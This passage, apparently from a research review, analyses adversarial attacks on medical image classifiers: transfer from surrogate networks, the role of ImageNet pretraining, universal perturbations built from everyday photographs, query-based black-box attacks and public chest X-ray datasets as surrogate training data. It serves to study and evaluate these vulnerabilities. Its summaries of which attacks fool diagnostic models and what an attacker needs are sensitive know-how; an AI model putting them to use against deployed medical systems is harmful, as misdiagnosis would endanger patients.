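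But the split between 15 and 5 depends on how it is calculated. Suppose some damage occurs only when both networks are pretrained, as we would expect if retained features explain the effect. That damage lowers one of the four figures, and averaging then assigns half of it to matching and half to the pretrained target. The same results can also be compared in sequence. With a random surrogate, the figure falls by 10 points when the target is pretrained, and it falls by another 11 when the surrogate is pretrained as well. By this calculation, the two explanations account for about equal shares of the effect.

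The averages also combine two target networks that behaved quite differently. The Inception-v3 target, attacked from a DenseNet-121, retained 63% of its AUC when both networks were pretrained and 78% to 80% in the other three combinations of starting weights. Pretraining made this target weaker only when the surrogate was pretrained too, as the retained-features explanation predicts. The DenseNet-121 target, attacked from an Inception-v3, retained 67% to 71% of its AUC when it was pretrained and 91% to 94% when it was not. The surrogate's starting weights made little difference, as the weaker-target explanation predicts.

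This pretrained DenseNet-121 did better than its randomly initialized counterpart when the attack came from another randomly initialized DenseNet-121, retaining 81% compared with 73%. When results for the two attacks are averaged, the supplement provides twelve comparisons across the three fields between pretrained and randomly initialized targets facing the same randomly initialized surrogate. The pretrained target did worse in only one, where a DenseNet-121 was attacked from an Inception-v3 on chest X-rays.

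That count is somewhat biased against the weaker-target explanation, because a randomly initialized surrogate may resemble the randomly initialized target more than the pretrained one. A fair test needs a surrogate that is equally unlike both targets, and the 2021 study had none. The single exception also comes from one training run of each target, so it could be due to chance.

### Pathology does not fit any of the explanations

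Pretraining left a lasting difference in the pathology networks, even though it did not improve their accuracy. If fine-tuning on 147,456 patches had erased every trace of ImageNet, the pretrained networks would have behaved like randomly initialized ones, and all four combinations would have given about the same result. With the same architecture, the results ranged from 47% to 82%.

The pattern differed by architecture. A pretrained Inception-v3 target retained about 82% of its AUC against either type of Inception-v3 surrogate, while a randomly initialized one retained 54% to 59%. Pretraining therefore seems to have made this target stronger, the opposite of what the weaker-target explanation predicts, and matching the surrogate's starting weights had an effect of only about 2 points. When the target and surrogate were both DenseNet-121, the same calculation gives an effect of 32 points.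 None of the three explanations predicts that two architectures trained on the same patches would differ this much.

### Attacking a target through its public parent

Outside medicine, researchers have tested the inherited weaknesses of fine-tuned networks more directly, by computing attacks on the public model from which the target was built. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) compared this approach, in which they fine-tuned the target directly from the surrogate, with two others. In one, they trained the surrogate and target separately from random weights. In the other, both started from a third network and then trained on different datasets. The surrogates and targets all classified digits or small photographs, and the attack was FGSM.

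In one task, the attack worked better when the surrogate and target started from the same pretrained model, and far better when the target started from the surrogate itself. The surrogate was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits and the target on 74 digits from another collection. At ε = 0.125, about six times the budget in the medical study, the target's accuracy on altered images stayed above 80% when the two networks were trained separately. It was 70.59% when both started from a model trained on photographs of house numbers, and 17.53% when the target started from the surrogate.

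The usual medical surrogate matches the common-start setup because it and the target both derive from an ImageNet model. The 17.53% figure therefore overstates the risk when two developers independently use the same public weights. The target may also have changed unusually little because it was fine-tuned on only 74 images.

Starting from the same pretrained network did not always improve transfer. In another task, Zhang, Song and colleagues started with a network trained on plain handwritten digits, then trained the surrogate on photographed house numbers and the target on synthetic digits on coloured backgrounds. They compared the target's accuracy under the surrogate's attack with its accuracy under a direct attack, and by this measure attacks transferred less well than between separately trained networks. They suggested that the handwritten digits were too different from the later images.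 Identical starting weights should have helped regardless of what the original images looked like, so the result fits retained features better, at least if those features need to be relevant to the new task.

The same study offers evidence against the explanation that fine-tuned networks are weaker targets. When the attacker had full access to the target, fine-tuned networks were harder to fool than networks trained from scratch. In a test with handwritten digits, fine-tuning from a house-number model raised accuracy under direct attack from 50.86% to 84.96%. General weakness therefore cannot explain why fine-tuned networks were more vulnerable to attacks computed on the model they were fine-tuned from.

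Transfer also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the parent. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018), the attacker altered an image so that the parent's internal responses resembled its responses to an image of another class. If the developer has frozen the early layers, they respond the same way in the target, so the newly trained layers receive nearly the same input as they would from the other image.

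This approach produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 92.6% of attempts on a face-recognition network in which only the final layer was new, and in 43.7% on a traffic-sign network with the first 10 of 16 layers frozen. For a flower classifier whose developer had updated every layer, the rate was 1.1%, although 37.25% of attempts still caused some error. The tasks and architectures also differed, so the drop does not measure the effect of freezing alone. Within the traffic-sign network, however, the attack worked best when it imitated responses at the tenth layer, the last one the target shared with its parent.

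One result from Wang, Yao and colleagues shows how a target's weakness can be mistaken for shared features. Their attacks on an iris-recognition network caused errors nearly 100% of the time whichever layer they imitated, but produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer less than 40% of the time when they imitated the shallower layers. The researchers found that the network was very sensitive to noise of any kind, so much of the apparent transfer came from its fragility.

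Later attacks show that updating every layer is not a reliable defence. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) altered images to distort the internal responses of a public vision transformer, concentrating on its most vulnerable layers. They tested the images on networks fine-tuned from that transformer for ten tasks. Averaged over tasks and three kinds of pretraining, the error rate was 93% after full fine-tuning and about 95% when the developer had kept the original weights fixed and trained small added components. These rates include images that the networks would have misclassified anyway, and the limit on changes to the images was about four times that of the medical study.

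The difference between 93% and 95% is small because the attack almost always succeeded, but two older attacks in the same tests left more room for a difference. Across the same tasks, the weaker one succeeded on average 51% of the time after full fine-tuning and 63% to 67% of the time when the original weights stayed fixed. Changing the inherited weights therefore seems to remove some of the shared weakness. But Zheng and colleagues computed every attack on the target's direct parent, which had the same architecture and original weights, so their results cannot separate the effect of identical weights from that of retained features.

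*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* found that attacks computed on a public backbone alone were nearly as effective as those made with full access to the target. The study covered 352 models from 21 families of backbones, built with four fine-tuning techniques on four datasets, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which includes it as a chapter. The finding is therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual network. But the same limitation applies, because the study doesn't show whether a different set of ImageNet weights would have worked as well for the attacker.

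### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train surrogates and targets of the same architecture on the same medical images, varying only their starting weights. The table shows what each explanation predicts for transfer, compared with pairs in which the surrogate and target start from different random weights.

| Starting weights of target and surrogate | Identical weights | Retained features | Weaker target |
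|---|---|---|---|
| Same ImageNet file | More | More | More |
| Two separately trained ImageNet files | No change | More | More |
| Same random numbers | More | No change | No change |
| ImageNet target, random surrogate | No increase | No increase | More |

The second row is the most informative because it keeps ImageNet training but removes the identical weights. Researchers might not need to train a new ImageNet model for this test, because Wang, Yao and colleagues noted that Google had released two versions of Inception-v3 with different weights, in 2015 and 2016. Anyone using them would first have to check that Google had not trained one version starting from the other's weights.

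To test whether pretrained targets are weaker, the researchers should also attack each target directly and record the smallest change that fools it. This attack needs no surrogate, so similarity between surrogate and target cannot distort the result. If a pretrained network were weaker, smaller changes would fool it than would fool a randomly initialized network with similar clean AUC.

Pretrained weights also differ from random ones in their typical size, which could affect transfer even without any ImageNet features. Raghu and colleagues controlled for this difference in their study of training speed by drawing new random weights for each layer with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights, which preserved their scale but destroyed the features. If attacks transfer no better between models initialized this way than between models with ordinary random initialization, scale does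 not explain the effect. Raghu and colleagues also copied only the first few pretrained layers and randomized the rest. Testing attacks between models initialized that way would show how much of the network the two models need to share.

Each of the five starting conditions (two ImageNet files, one fixed set of random numbers, fresh random numbers and the scale-only control) would need several training runs. Five runs of each would produce 25 networks and 600 ordered pairs for each architecture and medical field. The analysis should treat the networks as the independent units, because every network appears in 48 of those pairs.

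A good first experiment would be to train several new copies of the chest DenseNet-121, some pretrained and some randomly initialized, and attack them all from randomly initialized Inception-v3 surrogates. This would show whether pretraining makes this architecture more vulnerable on X-rays or whether the 2021 result came from one unusual network.

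## Whether the attacker needs medical images at all

Bortsova and colleagues trained all their surrogates on medical images, even those trained without any of the target's patients. But an attacker might be able to use everyday photographs instead if a fine-tuned classifier still responds to them much as the original ImageNet model did. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested this in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* and found that photographs often work, at least for an attacker who can read the target's weights.

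### Building one pattern for every image

Minagi and colleagues attacked classifiers that Hirano and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, updating every layer. One classifier sorts skin lesions into seven classes, another sorts retinal scans into four, and the third separates chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. The retinal scans are optical coherence tomography images, which show the retina in cross-section, while the 2021 transfer study used photographs of its surface.

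The algorithm for computing a universal perturbation starts with a pattern of zeros. It picks a photograph at random, adds the current pattern and runs the classifier. If the predicted class is the same as for the original photograph, the algorithm computes a small FGSM step away from that class and adds it to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it to fit. Minagi and colleagues used 100,000 photographs, once each.

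The attacker needs neither medical images nor medical labels to build the pattern. The skin classifier assigns any image, even a photograph of a dog, to one of its seven classes. The algorithm only searches for a pattern that changes that assignment, so the image doesn't need a correct diagnosis.

The parameter ζ is the size of the pattern as a percentage of the average image size in the medical dataset. For skin images and chest X-rays, "size" means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, so ζ limits the total change and some pixels can change more than others. For retinal scans, it means the largest single pixel value. Given the average image sizes that Hirano and colleagues published, ζ = 4% means a typical change of six or seven levels out of 255 on skin images and five or six on chest X-rays. On retinal scans, ζ = 8% allows changes of up to 20 levels. These attacks are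 considerably stronger than those in the 2021 transfer study, where the limit was about two and a half levels, although Minagi and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible.

### What photographs achieved

Minagi and colleagues measured the fooling rate, the share of medical test images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. On the pretrained Inception V3 classifiers at ζ = 4%, patterns built from photographs had a fooling rate of about 80% on skin images and 50% on chest X-rays. On retinal scans at ζ = 8%, the rate was about 60% with ImageNet photographs and 40% with photographs from Open Images, a separate public collection. The two collections gave similar results on the other tasks, so the attacker doesn't need the exact photographs used in pretraining.

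Random noise of the same size had far less effect on the same three classifiers. In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021), it changed 14% of labels on skin images, 3% on retinal scans and 2% on chest X-rays.

Patterns built from medical images still worked better. Hirano and colleagues had used them to fool the same chest X-ray classifier more than 80% of the time at ζ = 4%. Patterns built from photographs reached only about 50%, because the classifier labelled about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm builds a pattern to change as many labels as possible, so the resulting pattern mostly changed "pneumonia" to "normal". Half of the 540 test X-rays were already normal, and the pattern did not change their labels.

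A rate of 50% therefore understates the danger to patients, because at that rate the classifier called most X-rays normal, including most of those that showed pneumonia. Minagi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could raise the rate by balancing the photographs so that the classifier initially assigns a similar number of them to each class.

The other two architectures, ResNet50 and VGG16, gave broadly similar results except on skin images, where attacks built from photographs fooled ResNet50 about 70% of the time and VGG16 only 30% to 50%. On retinal scans, the attacks fooled both networks 60% to 70% of the time, slightly more often than Inception V3. On chest X-rays, they fooled all three networks about 50% of the time.

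### Choosing the wrong diagnosis

A targeted pattern pushes every image towards one chosen class. Minagi and colleagues tried two classes in each field on all three architectures, making 18 combinations. Patterns built from ImageNet photographs produced the chosen class more than 90% of the time in 12 combinations, while those built from medical images did so at least 97% of the time in all 18.

| Chosen class | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
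|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 98.8% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| Melanoma | 97.1% | 96.0% | 10.5% |
| Healthy retina | 98.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Abnormal vessels under the retina | 99.2% | 35.5% | 98.3% |
| Normal chest | 97.6% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pneumonia | 60.0% | 75.3% | 72.3% |

Some of these rates are less impressive than they look, because many images get the target label without any attack. About 65% of the skin images are labelled "harmless mole" anyway, and about half of the chest X-rays get each of their two labels. The melanoma attack on VGG16 failed completely, doing no better than random noise, which gave 8.8%. (The paper's text names ResNet50 as the network that resisted, but its table shows VGG16.) The pattern for abnormal retinal vessels on ResNet50 did only a little better than noise, which gave 26.1%. Open Images photographs also failed for melanoma on VGG16 and reached 48.3%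 for abnormal retinal vessels on ResNet50, so an unlucky choice of photographs is probably not the whole explanation.

The pneumonia results may be weaker because the classifier already labelled most photographs as pneumonia, which gave the algorithm few occasions to update the pattern. Minagi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the healthy retina class, but it doesn't fit their results, where success was at least 92%.

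### Classifiers that never learned from ImageNet

To test whether pretraining caused the vulnerability, Minagi and colleagues also trained an Inception V3 from random weights for each task. They trained these networks for 300 passes through the data, versus 50 for the pretrained ones, and attacked them with patterns twice as large. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Images | Pretrained, pattern from photographs | Random start, pattern from photographs | Random start, pattern from medical images | Random start, noise |
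|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | about 80% (ζ = 4%) | 50.0% (ζ = 8%) | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Retinal scans | 40–60% (ζ = 8%) | 75.3% (ζ = 16%) | 74.5% | 9.9% |
| Chest | about 50% (ζ = 4%) | 22.2% (ζ = 8%) | 45.9% | 0.4% |

The skin result is the best evidence that pretraining matters. A pattern built from photographs fooled the randomly initialized network less often than the pretrained one, even though the pattern used against it was twice as large. A pattern built from skin images still changed 92.7% of the randomly initialized network's labels, so that network was not hard to fool in general. The weaker effect was specific to photographs, as we would expect if the pretrained network had kept some of its responses to them.

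However, the randomly initialized skin network classified only 79.2% of test images correctly, compared with 87.7% for the pretrained one, so the lower fooling rate could partly reflect a network that had learned the task less well. There was also only one network of each kind. The comparison still fills part of the gap left by the 2018 skin studies, which tested only pretrained classifiers, but it doesn't measure transfer because there was no separate surrogate.

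On chest X-rays, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but the randomly initialized one was harder to fool with either kind of pattern. The rate fell from about 50% to 22.2% for photographs and from over 80% to 45.9% for medical images. Pretraining seems to have made this classifier more vulnerable to universal patterns in general, which fits the weaker-target explanation better than the one based on retained ImageNet features.

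The retinal result is evidence against ImageNet pretraining as the cause. A pattern built from photographs worked as well as one built from retinal scans, even though the network had never trained on photographs and so had no inherited ImageNet features.

The tie between the two patterns may be misleading, however. The retinal test set has four classes of equal size, so a pattern that sends every scan to a single class changes about 75% of the labels. Both rates are almost exactly 75%, which suggests that both patterns did this and that a smaller ζ might have revealed a difference. The table also cannot show whether pretraining made the retinal classifier easier to fool with photographs, because the pretrained and randomly initialized networks were tested with patterns of different sizes.

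An attack built from photographs may work on a network that was never trained on them because the attacker also has the network's gradients. Each gradient depends on the target's weights as well as the photograph, so the attacker can find a weakness even when the photograph has little to do with the task. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) had already shown that an attacker can build universal perturbations without any training images, although some basic knowledge of the data made them much more effective. The success of photographs is therefore weak evidence for inherited features unless the attack is less effective against a randomly initialized network at the same ζ.

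### Could the attacker really read the weights?

The study's main limitation is that its attacker computes every step from the target's own gradients. The study shows that such an attacker does not need medical images, but not that anyone can fool a classifier without seeing its weights.

Minagi and colleagues reply that the weights are often available. Some developers publish them, as with COVID-Net, an open-source network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Hospitals may also exchange trained models to avoid exchanging patient data. This is a fair point about those systems, and the results show developers that keeping the scans private gives little protection once the weights are public. The finding matters less for hospitals that exchange models, because an attacker inside one of them would probably have medical images anyway.

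They also reply that an attacker may be able to estimate hidden weights, because developers so often fine-tune well-known pretrained models. They cite the 2021 transfer study for this, but Bortsova and colleagues did not recover any target's weights. An attacker who followed that study's method would need labelled medical images to train a surrogate, and using photographs was supposed to remove that need. Even an attacker who starts from the right public weights doesn't have the target's weights, since fine-tuning can change them considerably.

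### Attacks without the target's gradients

Koga and Takemoto had already attacked classifiers for the same three medical tasks without using gradients. Their attacker sees only the classifier's output scores. The algorithm tries a small random change to the pattern and keeps it if the classifier's total confidence in its original answers falls across a set of images. Using the same measures of pattern size as Minagi and colleagues, the attack fooled the three architectures 72% to 79% of the time on skin images, 45% to 75% on retinal scans and 42% to 52% on chest X-rays.

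This attacker, however, needs medical images and many queries. Koga and Takemoto used 1,000 skin images and up to 5,000 rounds, and each round can require scoring every image twice, for a total of up to ten million scored images. They argue that the number of queries matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any image, but a hospital or company could easily notice or block so many requests. With only 100 skin images, the attack still fooled Inception V3 and VGG16 more than half the time, and ResNet50 about 30% of the time.

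Where attacks built from photographs had done badly, attacks built from medical images did better, even without gradients. Koga and Takemoto's patterns made VGG16 classify 79.0% of images as melanoma, compared with 10.5% for the patterns that Minagi and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs with full access to the weights. For abnormal retinal vessels on ResNet50, the figures were 93.5% and 35.5%. When the target class was a healthy retina, the photograph-based patterns did better, and the attack without gradients did no better than noise.

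An attacker can also avoid sending queries, as in the pathology attack described earlier, where one pattern fooled networks that weren't used to build it. In an earlier version of that work, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that a pattern built on images of colorectal tissue also lowered accuracy by about 20% on a separate collection of tumour images. The attacker didn't need images from the target's dataset, but still needed pathology images.

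Outside medicine, Ban and Dong attacked fine-tuned networks without knowing their tasks or weights. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, they built universal patterns from ImageNet photographs and a public pretrained network, then added them to the inputs of fine-tuned versions of that network. Their method makes the network's first layers respond as strongly as possible to the pattern, because those layers change least during fine-tuning. It also mixes in random noise of varying brightness and contrast to prepare the pattern for images that look different from ImageNet's.

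Averaged over ten tasks, the networks built on two ResNets misclassified 72% and 78% of altered images, and those built on a vision transformer misclassified 95%. The limit on changes was about five times that of the 2021 medical study, and the rates include images the networks would have misclassified anyway. The rates also differed widely between tasks. With one of the ResNets, the rate was 95% on one task and 11% on another.

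The attack's success also depends on how the public network was pretrained. Zheng and colleagues tested Ban and Dong's method on transformers whose users had updated every layer. The average error rate was 95% for one kind of self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from images without labels, and 23% for another. It was 34% for a transformer pretrained with ImageNet's labels, which is closer to the usual practice in medicine. The high success rates may therefore not carry over to a typical medical classifier, even before allowing for the difference between X-rays and everyday pictures.

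The attack in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* requires the victim's image but no training data from the task. It alters each image so that a public network's internal description of it changes as much as possible. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains a network to generate the alterations, using only ImageNet photographs and ImageNet classifiers, and tests them on seven other image collections, including birds, cars and aircraft. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a chosen wrong answer by altering an image until a public network's internal description of it matches that of a "threat image" from the desired class. Average success ranged from 61% to 100%, depending on which everyday pictures the attacker and the target used. To use this method against a medical classifier, an attacker would presumably need at least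 one medical image as the threat image.

None of these four studies includes a medical task. Nobody appears to have tested whether a pattern built only from photographs and public ImageNet weights fools a fine-tuned medical classifier. Zhang, Sang and colleagues ran the equivalent test on everyday pictures, comparing fine-tuned networks with ones trained from scratch. The networks released with the 2021 transfer study would allow the same comparison on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pathology slides.

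## Whether public datasets can stand in for another hospital's images

An attacker who trains a surrogate on medical images will often have to use a public collection, because the target hospital keeps its scans private. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this attacker by training surrogates on other patients from the target's own collection, which weakened the attacks but did not stop them. Images from a different hospital would probably be a poorer substitute, but the difference is hard to estimate because the chest X-ray study that comes closest to measuring it has serious flaws.

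### What a random split leaves unchanged

Two random halves of one dataset share scanners and labelling rules. Their patients came to the same hospital for similar reasons, and each disease is about equally common in both halves.

*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) uses three standard terms for what can change between hospitals. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis y given an image x. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of images, for example because another hospital has different X-ray machines. Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), how common each disease is. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the same image would get a different label at the other hospital.

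A random split keeps all three kinds of shift close to zero. Concept shift may be the worst for an attacker, because a surrogate can learn a rule that differs from the target's even if the two hospitals' images look alike.

### The public chest X-ray collections

Four large public collections supply most of the chest X-rays that researchers use, and an attacker could download them too. The image count for CheXpert comes from *CheXtransfer* (2021), and the others come from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes a free software library for chest X-ray data and models. The last two columns are calculated from counts by Cohen and colleagues, who kept one frontal image per patient.

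| Collection | Hospital | Images | Who or what assigned the labels | Lung edema | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | NegBio software | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | CheXpert software | 23% | 4% |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 158,626 | Physicians (27%), a neural network (the rest) | 0.2% | 3% |
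| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,095 | Both NegBio and CheXpert software | 3% | 5% |

In all four datasets, the labels come mainly from the written radiology reports. The share of patients labelled with edema (fluid in the lungs) is about a hundred times higher in CheXpert than in PadChest. That gap must partly reflect which patients each hospital X-rays and partly how the labels were made. Xiong and colleagues derived a theoretical bound on transfer that loosens as class proportions diverge, so it would guarantee much less transfer between these two hospitals than between two halves of one dataset.

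The choice of labelling software seems to matter less than human judgement. On the MIMIC-CXR reports, the two programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of cases for any finding, whereas three readers who relabelled part of ChestX-Ray14 did not all agree about airspace opacity in 10% of images. Cohen and colleagues also compared the original ChestX-Ray14 labels with later relabellings of the same images, using F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and reach 100% for perfect agreement. The scores were as low as 10% for pneumonia. That figure exaggerates the disagreement because one of the relabellings recorded only lung opacity, which Cohen and colleagues also counted as pneumonia.

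Cohen and colleagues then trained DenseNet networks on each collection and tested them on the others. The networks performed best on an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lungs, and worst on infiltration, a loosely defined term for hazy areas. Some pairs of networks both had a high AUC for a finding but disagreed about which patients had it. Good accuracy at the target hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate has learned the same rule as the target model.

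Starting weights may affect how well a network performs on another hospital's images. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that the AUC of a randomly initialized ResNet-50 trained on CheXpert fell by 0.18 when it was tested on MIMIC-CXR, a much larger drop than for an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121. The two networks also differed in architecture, and a randomly initialized DenseNet-121 did worse than the pretrained one on both datasets. Despite its title, the study concerns accuracy on ordinary images, not the kind of attacks discussed here. Still, it suggests that an attacker without the target's data might have an extra reason to use ImageNet weights.

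The public collections also represent some hospitals much better than others. About four fifths of the labelled frontal images listed in *TorchXRayVision* come from the United States, though it also includes 15,000 images from Vietnam and 9,000 from China. An attacker targeting a hospital in Boston can therefore find public images that match more closely than an attacker targeting a hospital in Nairobi can.

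Private datasets can also become public. TAIX Ray, a German collection, was released in February 2026, according to an updated version of *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI Across Multinational Public and Private* (2025). All ten models in that benchmark predated its release, so none could have trained on it. A developer who had trained on those scans while they were private would have lost whatever protection their secrecy gave.

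### Six chest X-ray networks attacking one another

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022, presented at a workshop in 2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues tested attacks between networks trained on different datasets. They had reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, and each used only one dataset.

They used six DenseNet-121 networks. Four were each trained on one of ChestX-Ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR. The fifth was trained on images from a pneumonia challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and the sixth on ChestX-Ray14, CheXpert and PadChest combined. The five trained on a single collection were ready-made networks from the TorchXRayVision library. Each network served as a surrogate against the other five and was also attacked directly, using its own weights. The attack was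 PGD with 25 steps and a budget of ε = 1/255, about two fifths of what Bortsova and colleagues allowed. Each evaluation in this test used 5,120 images from ChestX-Ray14.

#### What counts as a successful attack

When each image has one correct answer, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer to a wrong one. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, so an attack might swap the order of two correct findings or add a false one below a true one. CheXpert has a separate code for findings that the report describes as uncertain, and it is unclear whether changing an uncertain finding to "present" is an error.

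Ghamizi and colleagues proposed k-accuracy to deal with this. For each image, it compares the k labels that the network scores highest with the top k labels in the ground truth:

k-accuracy = (number of labels in both lists) / k

Suppose an image shows an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lungs, and the network's three highest scores are for edema, fluid and pneumonia. Two of the three match, so the 3-accuracy is 2/3. The 1-accuracy counts only the highest-scoring label. For both measures, a lower value under attack means more damage.

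The measure works for that image because it has exactly three findings. If an image shows only an enlarged heart, the other 17 labels are tied at zero, and two of them fill the remaining places in the true top three. A classifier that correctly ranks the enlarged heart first may score only 1/3. If an image shows no disease, arbitrary labels fill all three places. In Cohen and colleagues' counts, at least half of the ChestX-Ray14 patients had none of the listed findings. Unless Ghamizi and colleagues left such images out, even a perfect classifier would have scored low before any attack.

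Uncertain labels cause a further problem. CheXpert codes a positive finding as 1, a negative one as 0 and an uncertain one as −1. Sorting by these codes ranks an uncertain finding below a negative one, so the codes need changing before the measure makes sense.

#### The surrogate's training data made almost no difference

The table gives k-accuracy under attack for each target. The ranges cover the five surrogates trained on other data.

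| Target's training data | 1-accuracy, own weights | 1-accuracy, surrogates | 3-accuracy, own weights | 3-accuracy, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Ray14 | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% | 21.6–21.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% | 6.1–6.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% | 34.9–35.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% | 27.0–27.5% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% | 26.1–27.6% |
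| Combined | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% | 36.1–36.8% |

For a given target, switching the surrogate's dataset changed 1-accuracy by less than one percentage point and 3-accuracy by less than two. Taken at face value, this would mean one hospital's images work as well as another's for training a surrogate.

A more likely explanation is that the surrogate attacks did almost nothing. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report k-accuracy on clean images, so the damage cannot be measured directly. But a direct attack, which uses the target's weights, should do far more damage than a surrogate attack, and theirs was clearly stronger on 3-accuracy against only two of the six targets. On 1-accuracy, it was weaker than every surrogate attack against three targets. In the study by Finlayson and colleagues, a direct PGD attack had reduced a chest classifier's AUC to 0.000.

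When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the direct attack's budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, 3-accuracy fell from 34.6% to 13%. These figures seem to belong to the combined network, whose 3-accuracy was 32.1% under the direct attack at 1/255. Surrogate attacks at 1/255 left 3-accuracy at 36% or more, so they reduced it less than a direct attack with half the budget. The network's clean 3-accuracy may not have been much higher than 36%.

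Over the same range of budgets, 1-accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, although a larger budget should never make an attack less effective. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space of changes. They also tried a targeted attack, which pushed each network towards diseases that rarely occur together with the one it had originally predicted. This lowered the ChestX-Ray14 network's 1-accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 13.8% under the ordinary direct attack. Causing a particular error is normally harder than causing any error, so the ordinary attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

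#### Differences between the targets

Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the ChestX-Ray14 network is ten times as robust as the CheXpert network because its 1-accuracy was about 15%, while the CheXpert network's was below 2%. Differences between the datasets' labels could explain much of this gap even if the networks were equally robust. The most common finding in each dataset, infiltration in ChestX-Ray14 and lung opacity in CheXpert, has no label in the other. Whenever the CheXpert network gives lung opacity its highest score on a ChestX-Ray14 image, its answer counts as wrong, whether or not the image was attacked.

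All six networks have 18 outputs, including some for diseases missing from their training data. According to the library's model page on Hugging Face, those outputs were never trained and give random predictions. The RSNA data has labels for only two of the 18. The RSNA network's 1-accuracy was 7% to 8%, while picking one label at random would match the true top label about 5.6% of the time.

#### Attackers who know only the dataset, or nothing

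Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish a "graybox" attacker, who has only the target's dataset, from a "blackbox" attacker, who knows nothing about the target. They write that conclusions about robustness can change under these more realistic conditions, but they report results for neither attacker. Every surrogate in their transfer test had the target's architecture, which a blackbox attacker would not know. They also had only one DenseNet-121 per dataset, so they could not test a surrogate trained separately on the target's dataset.

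The surrogate trained on the combined data had the most overlap with the targets, because its training data included the collections used for three of them. It had no advantage. The ChestX-Ray14 network's 1-accuracy was 15.72% under attack from the combined surrogate and 15.66% to 15.81% under attack from the others. The RSNA images are relabelled images from ChestX-Ray14, so attacking the ChestX-Ray14 network with the RSNA surrogate tested a change of labels more than a change of hospital. Under that attack, 1-accuracy was 15.78%. If the surrogate attacks had any real effect, these two surrogates should have raised 1-accuracy more than the others did.

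The study also compared a DenseNet-121 with a ResNet-50, both trained on the combined data, but only under direct attack. Neither was consistently more robust. The comparison probably varied image size as well as architecture, because the library's ResNet-50 takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and its DenseNet-121 takes images of 224 by 224.

#### How the networks started

Ghamizi and colleagues do not say whether their networks started from ImageNet weights. The library's core networks come from Cohen and colleagues, who trained three on each dataset "with different weight initialization". This suggests random starts, since three networks loaded from one ImageNet file would have the same starting weights except in the output layer. The networks also take a single grey channel with pixel values from −1024 to 1024, whereas standard ImageNet weights expect three colour channels. *Diagnosing COVID-19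 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures* (2025) lists them as pretrained on chest X-rays, unlike its ImageNet networks, but they could still have been trained on ImageNet first.

The models therefore probably started from random weights, but this is unconfirmed. Either way, the study did not deliberately vary the starting weights, so it can't show whether shared ImageNet weights would make up for having another hospital's images.

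### Changing the data source outside medicine

Alecci and colleagues varied the data source more cleanly. For each task, they used one collection of 10,000 pictures from Bing and one from Google. They ran about 13,000 tests across the eight combinations in their scheme.

Alecci and colleagues give the success rates for these combinations only as charts, but the pattern is clear. Attacks did best in the four cases where the surrogate had the target's architecture, even though the data sources differed in two of them. When the architectures differed, most attacks largely failed, even with the same source. A mismatched source therefore reduced attack success less than a mismatched architecture did, though the researchers still describe the reduction from a mismatched source as non-negligible.

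Images from Bing and Google are much more alike than images from two hospitals. Alecci and colleagues checked both collections by hand using the same rules, which left little room for concept shift. They removed duplicates within each collection but do not describe checking for duplicates across the two, so the same photograph could have appeared in both. Their attacks were also much more visible than the medical ones. They accepted an average structural similarity to the originals as low as 0.4, whereas the FGSM images in the 2021 medical study averaged 0.92 or more.

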